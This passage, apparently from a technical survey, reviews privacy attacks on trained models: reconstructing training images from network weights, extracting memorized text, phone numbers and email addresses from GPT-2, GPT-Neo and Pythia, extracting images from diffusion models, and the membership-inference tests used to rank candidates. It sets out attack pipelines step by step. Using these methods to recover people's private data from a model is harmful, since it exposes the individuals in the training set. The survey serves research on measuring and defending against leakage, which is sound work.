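The attacker starts with random images and weights and adjusts them until the right-hand side matches the known parameters. Five hundred colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The network had about 4 million parameters, each of which gives one equation, so the equations could contain enough information to determine the images.

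Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of images from networks trained on 500 images. The recovered images closely resembled the originals, though with some noise. The researchers chose conditions that favoured reconstruction, training the networks for a million passes over the data and starting the first layer from unusually small values. The small starting values greatly improved the results. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

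An attacker would also have trouble finding the good reconstructions. The researchers ran the search 100 times with 1,000 candidate images each, then picked the best of the 100,000 results, some of which were noise, by comparing them with the real training set. In the experiment with 20 points, they could discard many false candidates without the training data because those candidates had small weights, but they didn't rely on this for the images.

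The attack did poorly in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, which used a larger network trained on faces. Its outputs had an average similarity to the nearest training image of less than 0.05, while Haim and colleagues regard scores above 0.4 as good. This average covers all the selected outputs, so a few could have scored higher. Still, *ImpMIA* (2025) describes all attacks of this kind as limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly simple networks.

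Researchers still don't fully understand why the search finds real images. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) defines a "KKT set" as any set of inputs that satisfies the theorem's conditions exactly. The training set is one, but there may be others, and the attacker can't identify the real one from the parameters alone. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) likewise notes that the attack may not recover the true images, particularly when the attacker knows little about the data in advance. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks trained on 100 examples, but calls the general conditions for reconstruction an open question. Another extension, by Loo and colleagues, needs the parameters from the start and end of training, according to *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*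 (2025).

The same equation can also be used to test membership. In *ImpMIA*, the attacker has a pool of candidate images and looks for those that best satisfy the theorem's conditions. Since the attacker can calculate each candidate's gᵢ directly, only the weights are unknown. A pool of 10,000 candidates has 10,000 unknown weights, whereas reconstructing 500 images without such a pool means solving for about 1.5 million pixel values.

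## Attacks that generate candidates and then test them for membership

A membership test is much more useful to an attacker who already has a pool of likely candidates, and a generative model can supply one. The attack then has two stages:

1. The attacker gets the model to generate many outputs, which become the candidates.
2. The attacker computes a membership score for each candidate and keeps the ones most likely to be copies of training data.

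The test no longer needs the false-positive rate of one in 10 billion from the exhaustive search, because the model has already ruled out almost every possible record. However, the attacker can now recover only what the model generates:

share of records recovered = share that appear among the candidates × share of those that the test selects.

If 60% of the target records appear among the candidates and the test selects 85% of those, the attacker recovers 51% of the targets. With a perfect test, the attacker would still recover only 60%.

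### The attack on GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) used this method on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it for about 12 passes over 40 GB of web text. Its loss on the training data was only about 10% lower than on new text, and many researchers assumed that a model that overfit so little wouldn't leak individual records.

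In their first attempt, the researchers generated 200,000 passages of 256 tokens from an empty prompt and ranked them by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this ranking is equivalent to the ordinary loss test. The top of the list included the full text of a common software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, which had both probably appeared many times in the training data. The candidates weren't varied enough, and several hundred were copies of the same guidelines. The test also gave many false positives on repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you", which is easy to predict whether or not it was in the training data.

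They improved both stages. To get more varied candidates, they either made the model's choices more random for the first 20 tokens or prompted it with five to ten tokens from web pages they had collected separately. They also added five membership scores that correct for how predictable a passage is. Two compare GPT-2's loss with that of a smaller version, which has less room to memorize. A third divides the loss by the passage's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. The fourth compares the model's perplexity on the passage with its perplexity on a lowercase copy, and the fifth uses the lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch.

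In an invented example of the zlib score, a repeated phrase has a loss of 0.1 and compresses to 30 bytes, while a list of unusual web addresses has a loss of 0.4 and compresses to 600 bytes. Perplexity ranks the phrase as more likely to be training data because its loss is lower. The zlib score divides loss by compressed size, which gives 0.0033 for the phrase and 0.0007 for the addresses, so it ranks the addresses as more likely.

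For each combination of generation method and score, Carlini and colleagues picked 100 distinct passages from the 1,000 highest-ranked. They searched for these online, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 contained memorized text:

| Membership score | Empty prompt | More random opening | Prompt from a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
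| Lowest perplexity in a 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Comparison with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Comparison with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with lowercase copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

In total, they found 604 distinct memorized passages among the 1,800 they checked, including contact details for 16 private individuals. All the scores in a column ranked the same 200,000 passages, so a better membership test alone raised the number of memorized passages found with an empty prompt from 9 to 59.

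The zlib score mostly found widely copied material, such as headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string. The comparison with the small model found 13 such strings, so it may be the better test for an attacker looking for secrets. Because the researchers checked only highly ranked passages, the table shows how precise each test was but not how much memorized text it missed.

*AttenMIA* (2026) repeats the procedure with a score based on GPT-2's attention, the internal weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers generated 14,000 continuations of web text and measured how much each overlapped with the page's real continuation. Among the 1,000 closest and 1,000 most distant matches, the new score correlated with overlap at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best older score, which used zlib. But overlap doesn't prove memorization. One of the paper's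 two examples is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue without having memorized any particular page. The new score also requires white-box access, while the older ones need only token probabilities.

### Choosing the right ending

In the GPT-2 attack, any memorized passage counted as a success, whereas the goal of targeted extraction is to recover the rest of one particular passage. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes the same two stages for targeted extraction: the model generates several possible endings, and a membership test ranks them.

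Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how much the choice of membership test matters. They used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 1,000 passages of 100 tokens that each appeared once in its training data. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 candidate endings, and counted a success only if the top-ranked candidate matched the real ending exactly.

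The table shows the results for the best of their generation methods, averaged over five trials:

| Score used to rank the endings | Correct ending ranked first |
|---|---|
| Min-K% | 51.0% |
| S-ReCaLL | 50.9% |
| Likelihood | 50.8% |
| zlib | 50.1% |
| Min-K%++ | 47.3% |
| Comparison with lowercase copy | 43.7% |

Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the ending, so it ranks these equally long endings in the same order as loss. Min-K% uses only the least likely 20% of tokens, on the theory that even the hardest words to predict in a memorized passage should be fairly probable. None of the other ten scores beat likelihood by more than 0.2 percentage points. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the best score again led by only 0.2 points (49.2% against 49.0%).

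The zlib and lowercase scores had worked far better than perplexity on GPT-2, but here they did worse than likelihood, probably because they correct for differences in how predictable passages are. That correction helped with GPT-2's samples, which ranged from repeated phrases to error logs. Twenty endings for the same opening are usually about equally predictable, so the correction mostly adds noise.

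### Confirming an extraction

Ranking always produces a top candidate, even when all 20 are wrong, so an attacker who doesn't have the original must also judge whether that candidate is correct. Al Sahili and colleagues took the top-ranked ending for each opening and tested whether membership scores could separate the correct endings from the incorrect ones.

The best score was S-ReCaLL, which was designed for targeted extraction. It compares the ending's loss on its own with its loss after the known opening. Suppose two endings each have a loss of 0.1 after their openings. One is a stock phrase with a loss of 0.3 on its own, and the other is a string of unusual names with a loss of 3 on its own. The opening reduces the stock phrase's loss by a factor of 3 and the names' loss by a factor of 30. The larger reduction is much stronger evidence that the model memorized the names as a continuation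 of their opening.

S-ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for likelihood. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 41% of the correct extractions. The precision follows from the number of correct guesses. With likelihood ranking, about 508 of the 1,000 top-ranked endings are correct and 492 are wrong, so the test flags

0.409 × 508 ≈ 208 correct endings and 0.05 × 492 ≈ 25 wrong ones.

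The precision is 208/233, or about 89%. A false-positive rate of 5% is workable here because half the guesses were right before the test began, but it would be too high for searching a long list of mostly wrong candidates. The plain likelihood test catches 37% of the correct endings at the same false-positive rate, for a precision of 88%. An attacker can keep 95% of the correct endings by loosening S-ReCaLL's threshold, but the false-positive rate rises to 42% and the precision falls to 70%.

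The passages came from a public extraction challenge whose designers chose examples that were fairly easy to extract. An attacker using ordinary documents would start with a smaller share of correct guesses. If the test's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall quickly:

| Guesses that are correct before the test | Flagged guesses that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50.8% | 89% |
| 10% | 48% |
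| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

An AUC of 0.88 is also much higher than strong membership tests achieved on typical web pages in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, but the tasks are different. Every correct ending here is one that the model has just generated in full, so these passages are among the most strongly memorized in its training data, while the wrong endings are the model's own failed attempts. The attacker also assumes that the opening came from the training data. The test therefore only distinguishes right endings from wrong ones, and a good result doesn't show that it could detect whether an arbitrary document was in the training data.

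Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether the wording of the endings alone revealed which were right. A classifier that used only which words each ending contained, without querying the model, had an AUC of 0.64 on the larger set. S-ReCaLL reached 0.875, so most of its performance came from the model. They also found that including the opening in the score lowered the likelihood test's AUC from 0.83 to 0.70. The opening is genuine whether the ending is right or wrong, so its loss adds variation unrelated to whether the ending is right.

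### Phone numbers in fine-tuned models

In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned two small open models on Enron emails. Among 14,500 ordinary emails, they included 2,000 that contained a phone number. Half of these appeared once in the training data, and the rest appeared two to five times. The attacker supplied the text before the number and took the model's most likely continuation, so there was only one candidate per email. The table shows how often every digit was correct:

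| Fine-tuned model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Training made three passes over the data, so even the single-copy numbers came up three times. Each of the other columns covers 250 emails, and the small dip for Llama between three and four copies is within sampling error. Al Sahili and colleagues don't report how many numbers the models could produce before fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have already memorized some of the numbers.

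Across all 2,000 emails, the single guess was right 47% of the time for Llama and 64% for Qwen. If all ten-digit numbers were equally likely, a blind guess would succeed once in 10 billion attempts, and identifying the number would take 33 bits. The model supplied nearly all of that information in the first stage. The membership test then had to indicate only whether the guess was right, which takes at most one more bit. Likelihood alone did this with an AUC of 0.91 on both models, and no other score was more than about 0.01 better on either.

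### Repeated images as a membership test

Image generators usually return only a picture, so an attacker can't compute the loss. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used the consistency of the model's outputs as the membership test. Two runs with the same caption start from different random noise, so they normally produce different pictures. If many runs produce almost the same picture, the model has probably memorized it.

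In "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", Carlini et al. attacked Stable Diffusion, an open model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. They flagged a picture as memorized if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another. Comparing whole pictures gave false matches between unrelated images with plain grey backgrounds, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and required every pair of corresponding tiles to be similar.

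The attack recovered 94 training images almost exactly. Visual inspection of the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures added 13 close copies, though the researchers give the total as 109. The test identified 50 memorized images without a false positive. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the researchers searched for duplicated images.

This test detects only images that the model produces often. If a caption leads to the memorized image 4% of the time, the attacker can expect 20 copies among 500 pictures and will almost certainly see at least ten. At 1%, the attacker can expect five copies and has only about a 3% chance of seeing ten or more. An image that passes the test is therefore already easy to extract, and one that appears once in 500 runs would go undetected even though the attacker had generated it.

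The results varied between models. Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images whose captions were most duplicated. Nasr and colleagues also tried unusual images that weren't duplicated, and extracted three of 500 from Imagen but none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion.

*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts the method to models fine-tuned on a few pictures, for example of one person. The attacker generates many more pictures than there were training images and groups the similar ones, making the definition of "similar" stricter until the number of groups equals the presumed number of training images. From each group, the attacker takes the picture closest to the rest as the reconstruction of a training image.

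#### Detection and extraction on the same images

Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and compared the two attacks. For membership inference, they used LiRA with the model's loss as the score. A diffusion model's loss depends on how much noise the attacker adds to the image. With very little noise, the model can estimate the noise easily for any image, and with too much, the image is unrecognizable. The attack worked best with a fairly small amount of noise, where it detected 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaging the loss over several noise samples and a mirrored copy of the image raised the share of members detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 7% to 44%. LiRA detected only 8.4% of members at that rate on the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the previous section.

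For extraction, the researchers generated about a million images from the 16 models and compared each with the training set. They found 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. Because they used the training data to find the matches, an attacker with a perfect membership test could have recovered roughly the same number from those million candidates. The researchers might have found others by generating more images, but detection identified a much larger share of the training data.

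The two attacks also favour different images. The easiest images to detect looked unlike the rest of CIFAR-10, and the hardest all had an exact duplicate in the dataset. A reference model trained without one copy may still have trained on the other, so LiRA finds little difference between models trained with and without that copy. With Stable Diffusion, duplication was the main reason extraction worked. A heavily duplicated image can therefore be easy to extract even though LiRA gives little evidence that any particular copy was in the training data.

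### Recent work on music generators

Many newer image and audio generators use flow matching, which also turns noise into data but follows a straight path between them. A point on the path is a mixture

x(λ) = (1 − λ) × noise + λ × recording,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. The model learns to predict the velocity, which is the recording minus the noise. Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, built a membership test from this prediction:

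1. The attacker mixes the recording with random noise at a chosen λ.
2. The model predicts the velocity from the mixture.
3. The attacker adds (1 − λ) times the predicted velocity to the mixture. If the prediction is perfect, the result is the original recording.
4. The attacker measures the error, averages it over 100 noise samples, and repeats the process for 11 values of λ.
5. A small classifier uses the 11 averages to decide whether the recording was in the training data.

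The gap between members and non-members was small at both ends of the path and largest near the middle. Suppose the noise and the recordings have equal variance. At λ = 0.5, the model sees half their sum and has to predict their difference. The sum and difference of two independent quantities with equal variance are uncorrelated, so no simple linear rule helps. The model has to rely on finer patterns, and some of the patterns it learns belong only to the training recordings. With noise variance σ₀² and data variance σ₁², the predicted peak is at

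λ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²).

Using the more general version of this formula, Sesmat and colleagues predicted a peak at 0.52 for a model trained on about 200 hours of classical piano, and observed it between 0.5 and 0.6. For photographs of faces, which fit the assumptions poorly, they predicted a peak at 0.45 and observed it between 0.6 and 0.7. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) also reports the largest difference between training and validation data near the middle of the path, at 0.45 to 0.55.

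On the piano model, the test had an AUC of 0.91. Using only the error at the best value of λ gave 0.67, and two attacks adapted from diffusion models gave 0.72 and 0.83. The gap between members and non-members grew throughout training while the loss on new recordings was still falling, so a developer watching for overfitting wouldn't have noticed it. The gap was larger for bigger models and smaller for bigger datasets.

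The classifier needs examples of known members and non-members, which an outside attacker may not have. The members and non-members were also recordings of different compositions, because the dataset's standard split keeps all recordings of a piece together. A model that has learned a piece might have a low error on any performance of it, so some of the 0.91 may come from recognizing the composition rather than the recording.

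Sesmat and colleagues tested only membership. Their step 3 can't be used to extract music, because at λ = 0.5 the attacker makes the mixture from the recording itself and so must already have it. There is less evidence on whether music generators reproduce their training data. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) reports 5,566 repeated recordings in the model's training set, which gave reason to expect some memorization. The researchers compared the model's outputs with the training data, listened to the 50 closest matches, and found no copies. But this check covers only the music the model happened to generate, and copying can be rare. Even among captions chosen for heavy duplication, Stable Diffusion reproduced a training image for only about one in 3,000.

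### Whether proposing or testing limits the attack

For targeted extraction from language models, most of the evidence suggests that success depends more on generating candidates than on ranking them. When Al Sahili and colleagues generated only one ending per opening, leaving nothing to rank, it was correct 45.0% of the time. Ranking by likelihood raised this to 49.7% with five candidates, 50.8% with 20 and 51.1% with 100. Changing the model made a far larger difference. With 20 candidates, success rose from 19.8% for a 125-million-parameter model to 70.6% for a 6-billion-parameter one. Across the eight models they tested, the best membership score never beat likelihood by more than half a percentage point.

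The researchers don't report how often the correct ending was among the candidates, so some doubt remains. An ending that the model generates 10% of the time will appear at least once in 88% of sets of 20, but choosing by likelihood will miss it if a wrong ending in the set is more probable. A better test might identify the correct ending in such cases. All the scores in the study use the target model's own probabilities, without a separate reference model, so they may fail on the same passages.

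Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, did use one. Their attacker has a document with personal details blacked out, as in a published court judgment, and wants to recover them from a model fine-tuned on the original. Earlier attacks prompted the model with only the text before the gap. Meng and colleagues instead gave the model the whole document and asked it to rewrite the text with the gaps filled, repeating this 40 times for each missing detail to collect candidates. They then ranked the candidates by loss, with or without a correction based on the model before fine-tuning. The table shows how often the top candidate was correct on Llama 3.1 8B:

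| Method | Court judgments | Enron emails | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier candidates, ranked by perplexity | 13.2% | 19.1% | 11.7% |
| New candidates, ranked by loss | 25.4% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| New candidates, ranked with the reference model | 25.7% | 33.3% | 28.9% |

Better candidates raised success by 12 to 16 percentage points, while the better ranking added less than two. But a poor test can still fail to select good candidates, and success on the court judgments fell to 19.7% when Meng and colleagues simply subtracted the reference model's loss. Some of the correct answers may be guesses rather than leaks, since the attack did better on locations, which include frequently mentioned cities, than on people's names. The researchers tested only documents used in fine-tuning, so they can't tell guesses from leaks.

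The membership test matters more when the attacker has no particular record in mind. With GPT-2, changing only the membership score increased the yield more than sixfold, because the test had to find memorized text among 200,000 unrelated passages. Even then, the attack can recover only examples that appear among the candidates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, matching a million generated images directly against the training set recovered only 2.5% of it, although LiRA could detect most of the training images when the attacker already had them.

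## Audits of open models: weak membership tests beside verbatim extraction

In the controlled experiments, researchers mostly chose at random which records a model trained on. Auditors of a finished model instead have to find texts it didn't train on, and any difference between those texts and the training data can look like evidence of membership. Many published attacks on language models succeeded because of such differences. When the two sets of texts are better matched, most membership tests do only slightly better than chance, even on models that output parts of their training data word for word.

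### Benchmarks that gave away the answer

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written in 2023 or later. A model released between those dates can't have trained on the later articles, so the labels are correct. But the later articles mention different years and events, so someone could sort many of them correctly without access to the model.

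Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested blind baselines, which guess membership from the text alone. On WikiMIA, a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, detected 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack. Blind baselines also beat the published attacks on the other seven benchmarks in the study. An attack that loses to a blind baseline may still get some information from the model, but its score is not evidence that it does.

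Duan and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with dates in a benchmark called MIMIR. Its members come from the training part of the Pile, an 800 GB public collection of text, and its non-members from the part its creators held out. Most attacks performed close to chance. Duan and colleagues also removed held-out texts that overlapped heavily with the training data, because a text is not clearly a non-member if the model trained on a near copy.

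This filtering can introduce a new difference. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document that occurs twice in a collection. Deduplication leaves one copy if both land in the training part, but both survive if they land in the held-out part, because the filter compares held-out texts only with the training data. Filtering also makes the non-members more unusual than ordinary text. On some versions of MIMIR, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

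Flawed benchmarks are still common. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked.

### Tests on matched texts

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within a single training run. Developers shuffle the training data, so the text a model has already seen should resemble the text still to come. Wang and colleagues used Pythia, a set of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They took each model near the end of its first pass over the data and compared text it had seen with text it hadn't.

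Blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected on matched texts. Six published attacks did no better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so these tests could have missed a true AUC of 0.52 but not one of 0.6.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat stronger signal in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A bag-of-words classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on the resulting dataset.

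The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples was the zlib score, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68. On text from the first and largest stage of training, no attack averaged more than 0.61. The type of text made a large difference, as these averages for the eight strongest attacks show:

| Training text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 |
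| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 0.61 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| School maths problems written for a dataset | 0.88 |
| The same kind of problems with worked reasoning | 0.90 |

Repetition doesn't fully explain the pattern. On average, the general web pages appeared nine times in the training data, while the problems with worked reasoning appeared 1.25 times.

Some of the remaining signal may come from the choice of texts. The overlap filter removes non-members made of common phrases, and a classifier that ignores word order might not detect the resulting difference. On the other hand, none of the 15 attacks involved training reference models. Banaei and colleagues reached 0.767 on one of these models with an unusually close reference model.

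Shi and colleagues then dropped the matching and chose members at random. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 but lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. A poorly matched benchmark can therefore make an attack look either more or less effective than it is.

### Two attacks with near-perfect scores

The attack in *AttenMIA* reached an AUC of 0.996 or more on WikiMIA passages of 32 tokens. The attack trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns for labelled members and non-members. These patterns depend on the words in the passage, so the classifier could learn to recognize older articles whether or not the model had memorized them. The paper's main results include no blind baseline, meaning a classifier that sees only the text and not the model. On passages of 128 tokens, the attack's two versions averaged AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93, while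 a bag-of-words classifier in *Leak It* reached 0.97 on WikiMIA passages of 128 and 256 tokens.

On MIMIR, the stronger version scored from about 0.7 on general web pages to almost 1 on computer code and maths exercises. But the plain loss test also scored at least 0.86 on the code and exercises, so either the model had memorized these texts unusually well or the training texts were easy to tell apart from the others. Running the same classifier on the attention patterns of a model trained on neither group would help show which.

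*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of up to 0.9998. The attack slightly changes the model's parameters to raise its loss on a question and answer, then measures how far the model's internal state moves. This distance should differ between memorized answers and new ones.

The experiment gives the attacker two large advantages. Ranjan and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the members to make them memorize the answers. Their non-members were either facts from after the models' original training or questions with deliberately wrong answers. A model that has learned geography will give "Lyon" a low probability as the capital of France even if it never trained on that question, so the attack may partly detect false answers. Changing the model's state contributed little, since removing all the measurements taken after the change lowered the AUC for a Llama model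 only from 0.960 to 0.950.

So neither attack has passed the check that the earlier ones failed. Both may work to some extent, but these scores don't show how well they would detect an ordinary training document among similar texts.

### Email addresses and phone numbers from Pythia

In *Leak It*, Maricato tested for both membership and extraction in the same family of models, using only text that the models generated. To test membership, he gave each model the opening of a document and sampled several continuations. He then scored how much of the real continuation appeared in the samples, or how closely the samples resembled one another.

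On MIMIR, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.646, so the text of members and non-members differed somewhat, although a classifier that looked only for dates was close to chance. Adding the best score from the samples raised the AUC by 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.024), which was not a significant improvement over using the text alone.

The extraction test used 500 other documents from the Pile's training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number:

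1. Maricato gave the model the text immediately before the address or number.
2. He sampled 32 continuations and checked whether any contained exactly the right one.
3. He repeated the test with the opening of an unrelated document, to catch addresses that the model produces in any context.
4. He counted a document as leaked only if the model produced the address or number after its own opening and not after the unrelated one.

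The 6.9-billion-parameter model leaked 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%. Email addresses leaked more often (64 of 300) than phone numbers (19 of 200). Without the control in step 3, the count for email addresses would have been 80.

Larger models leaked more:

| Parameters | Documents leaked |
|---|---|
| 410 million | 5.6% |
| 1 billion | 8.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 12.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 16.6% |

Models of every size produced the address or number around 6% of the time after an unrelated opening. The largest model's leak rate was 35.8% when code, markup or configuration preceded the address or number, and 12.1% when ordinary prose did.

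Maricato found no benefit from deduplication. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile leaked 14.0% of the documents, compared with 12.8% for the standard model. The difference was not significant. However, EleutherAI trained both models on the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated one made about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset.

### Memorized or guessed?

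The control removes addresses that a model also produces after unrelated openings, but not those it can work out from the document's own opening. If a document reads "Contact Jane Smith at Example University", a model might guess jane.smith@example.edu without having seen it. The opening of an unrelated document wouldn't contain Jane Smith's name, so Maricato's test would count the guess as a leak.

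Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found that such clues matter a great deal. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' training data in 32 languages. For each one, they measured how much of it already appeared in the preceding text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, were:

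| | Correctly completed | Average overlap when correct | Average overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by only one or two digits.

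These results don't show that Pythia guessed its 83 answers. Luo and colleagues generated only the most likely continuation for each prompt, while Maricato sampled 32. The studies also used different models and documents, and their success rates were far apart. Overlap doesn't rule out memorization either, because a model can memorize Jane Smith's address even when the address could be guessed from her name.

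Maricato argues that a model can't reproduce a non-member's address or number by chance, which is reasonable for a random phone number but not for an address built from a name. The rise with model size doesn't prove memorization either, since larger models should be better at both memorizing and guessing. The most useful missing control is the same test on addresses and numbers from the Pile's held-out documents. If Pythia reproduced 2% of those, most of the 16.6% would be memorization, and if it reproduced 15%, almost none would be.

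### High probability and increased probability

Suppose that an attacker can extract a passage but can't tell whether the developer trained on it. Liu, Evans and Xiong explain this with the distinction described in the first section: extraction depends on how probable the passage is, and membership inference on how much training raised that probability. Two invented cases show the difference:

| | Probability without training on it | Probability after training on it | Increase | Average attempts to extract it |
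|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous passage | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 times | 1.7 |
| Random secret | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times | 100,000 |

The model outputs the famous passage about 60% of the time, but it would have done so half the time without training on it, perhaps because many other pages quote it. An attacker who initially thought membership was 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 55% after seeing the model output the passage. Knowing the exact probability of that output would help only if models trained without the passage rarely reached 60%.

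The secret is the opposite case. Its probability is far above what a model not trained on it would give. An attacker who already has the secret and can look up its probability has strong evidence of membership. Someone trying to extract it would need about 100,000 queries on average and a way to recognize the right answer.

Liu, Evans and Xiong state this separation as a theorem, but their proof has a gap because it compares upper limits on the success of the two attacks, and a higher limit doesn't show that an attack succeeds more often. A simpler example supports the claim. Suppose a developer always deletes a certain page before training. Nobody can then tell from the model whether the page was in the original dataset, and for that page the training procedure is differentially private with ε = 0. The model may still output a famous passage from the page because it learned the passage elsewhere.

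#### Counting the queries

Because membership tests can miss this risk, Liu, Evans and Xiong propose measuring extraction directly. They call a service (l, b)-inextractable for a protected collection if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any passage of l tokens from it. If p is the highest probability of obtaining any such passage in one query, then

b = −log₂ p.

The famous passage has b = 0.7 and the secret has b = 16.6. A collection containing both has b = 0.7, since the definition depends on the most exposed passage. A passage that the model always outputs has b = 0.

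The probability p also depends on the settings the attacker chooses. Many services let users restrict the model to its k most likely tokens and adjust how evenly it chooses among them. If the correct token ranks r-th, these settings can raise its probability to at most 1/r, because r − 1 other tokens are always at least as likely. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, of which 48 rank first, one ranks second and one ranks fourth. The limit for the whole passage is ½ × ¼ = ⅛, so b = 3 and the attacker needs at least eight queries on average.

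To reach that limit, an attacker would have to know each token's rank and change the settings at every step, so the estimate is a deliberate worst case for settings. It is less certain to be a worst case for prompts. In the experiments by Liu, Evans and Xiong, the full text before a passage was the best prompt on average, but another prompt might still work better.

#### Measurements on Enron emails

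Liu, Evans and Xiong fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and compared the probability of short fragments before and after. Some fragments, like the famous passage, were already likely before fine-tuning, and their probability barely changed. Others, like the secret, became far more likely but were still hard to extract.

They also compared extraction cost with four membership scores. Plain loss and Min-K%, which measure how likely a text is under the model, correlated more closely with extraction cost than the zlib score and a comparison with a reference model did. The reference comparison detected members best but correlated least with extraction cost. This may help explain why Hayes and colleagues, whose membership test also relied on reference models, found no correlation between the two attacks.

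The two attacks also exposed different emails. The easiest emails to extract included form letters, standard notices, and distinctive texts whose openings left few plausible continuations. The membership test depended mainly on how much more likely an email was under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model, so an auditor who ran only that test could miss some of the emails that were easiest to extract.

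Emails in the training data were usually only slightly easier to extract than comparable emails outside it, although the relative gap grew with the length of the passage. Some emails outside the training data were also easy to extract. Training with differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering ε made little further difference, especially for passages of ten tokens. The model could probably have predicted much of the text that was still extractable without training on that particular email.

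### A small exposed group in a weak average

A near-chance average can also hide a few exposed records, as it did in Knolle and colleagues' medical datasets. Suppose a share s of members score above every non-member and the test can't tell the others from non-members. The AUC is then

s + (1 − s) / 2.

| Share of members fully exposed | AUC | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
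| 1% | 0.505 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.525 | 5.1% |
| 16.6% | 0.583 | 16.7% |

Given the standard error in Wang and colleagues' tests, an AUC of 0.505 is indistinguishable from chance. But an AUC of 0.505 could also mean that the test detects 1% of the training documents perfectly and does no better than chance on the rest. In a training set of a million documents, that 1% would be 10,000 exposed documents. The true-positive rate at a strict threshold reveals such a group more clearly.

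Wang and colleagues also reported a stricter measure, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. It was between 0.6% and 1.6% for every combination of attack and model except one attack on the smallest model, which reached 2.5%. If the tests had singled out even 5% of the members, the rate would have been about 6%. Either fewer than 5% of the members were exposed in random text from the Pile, or the tests ranked too many predictable non-members above the exposed ones.

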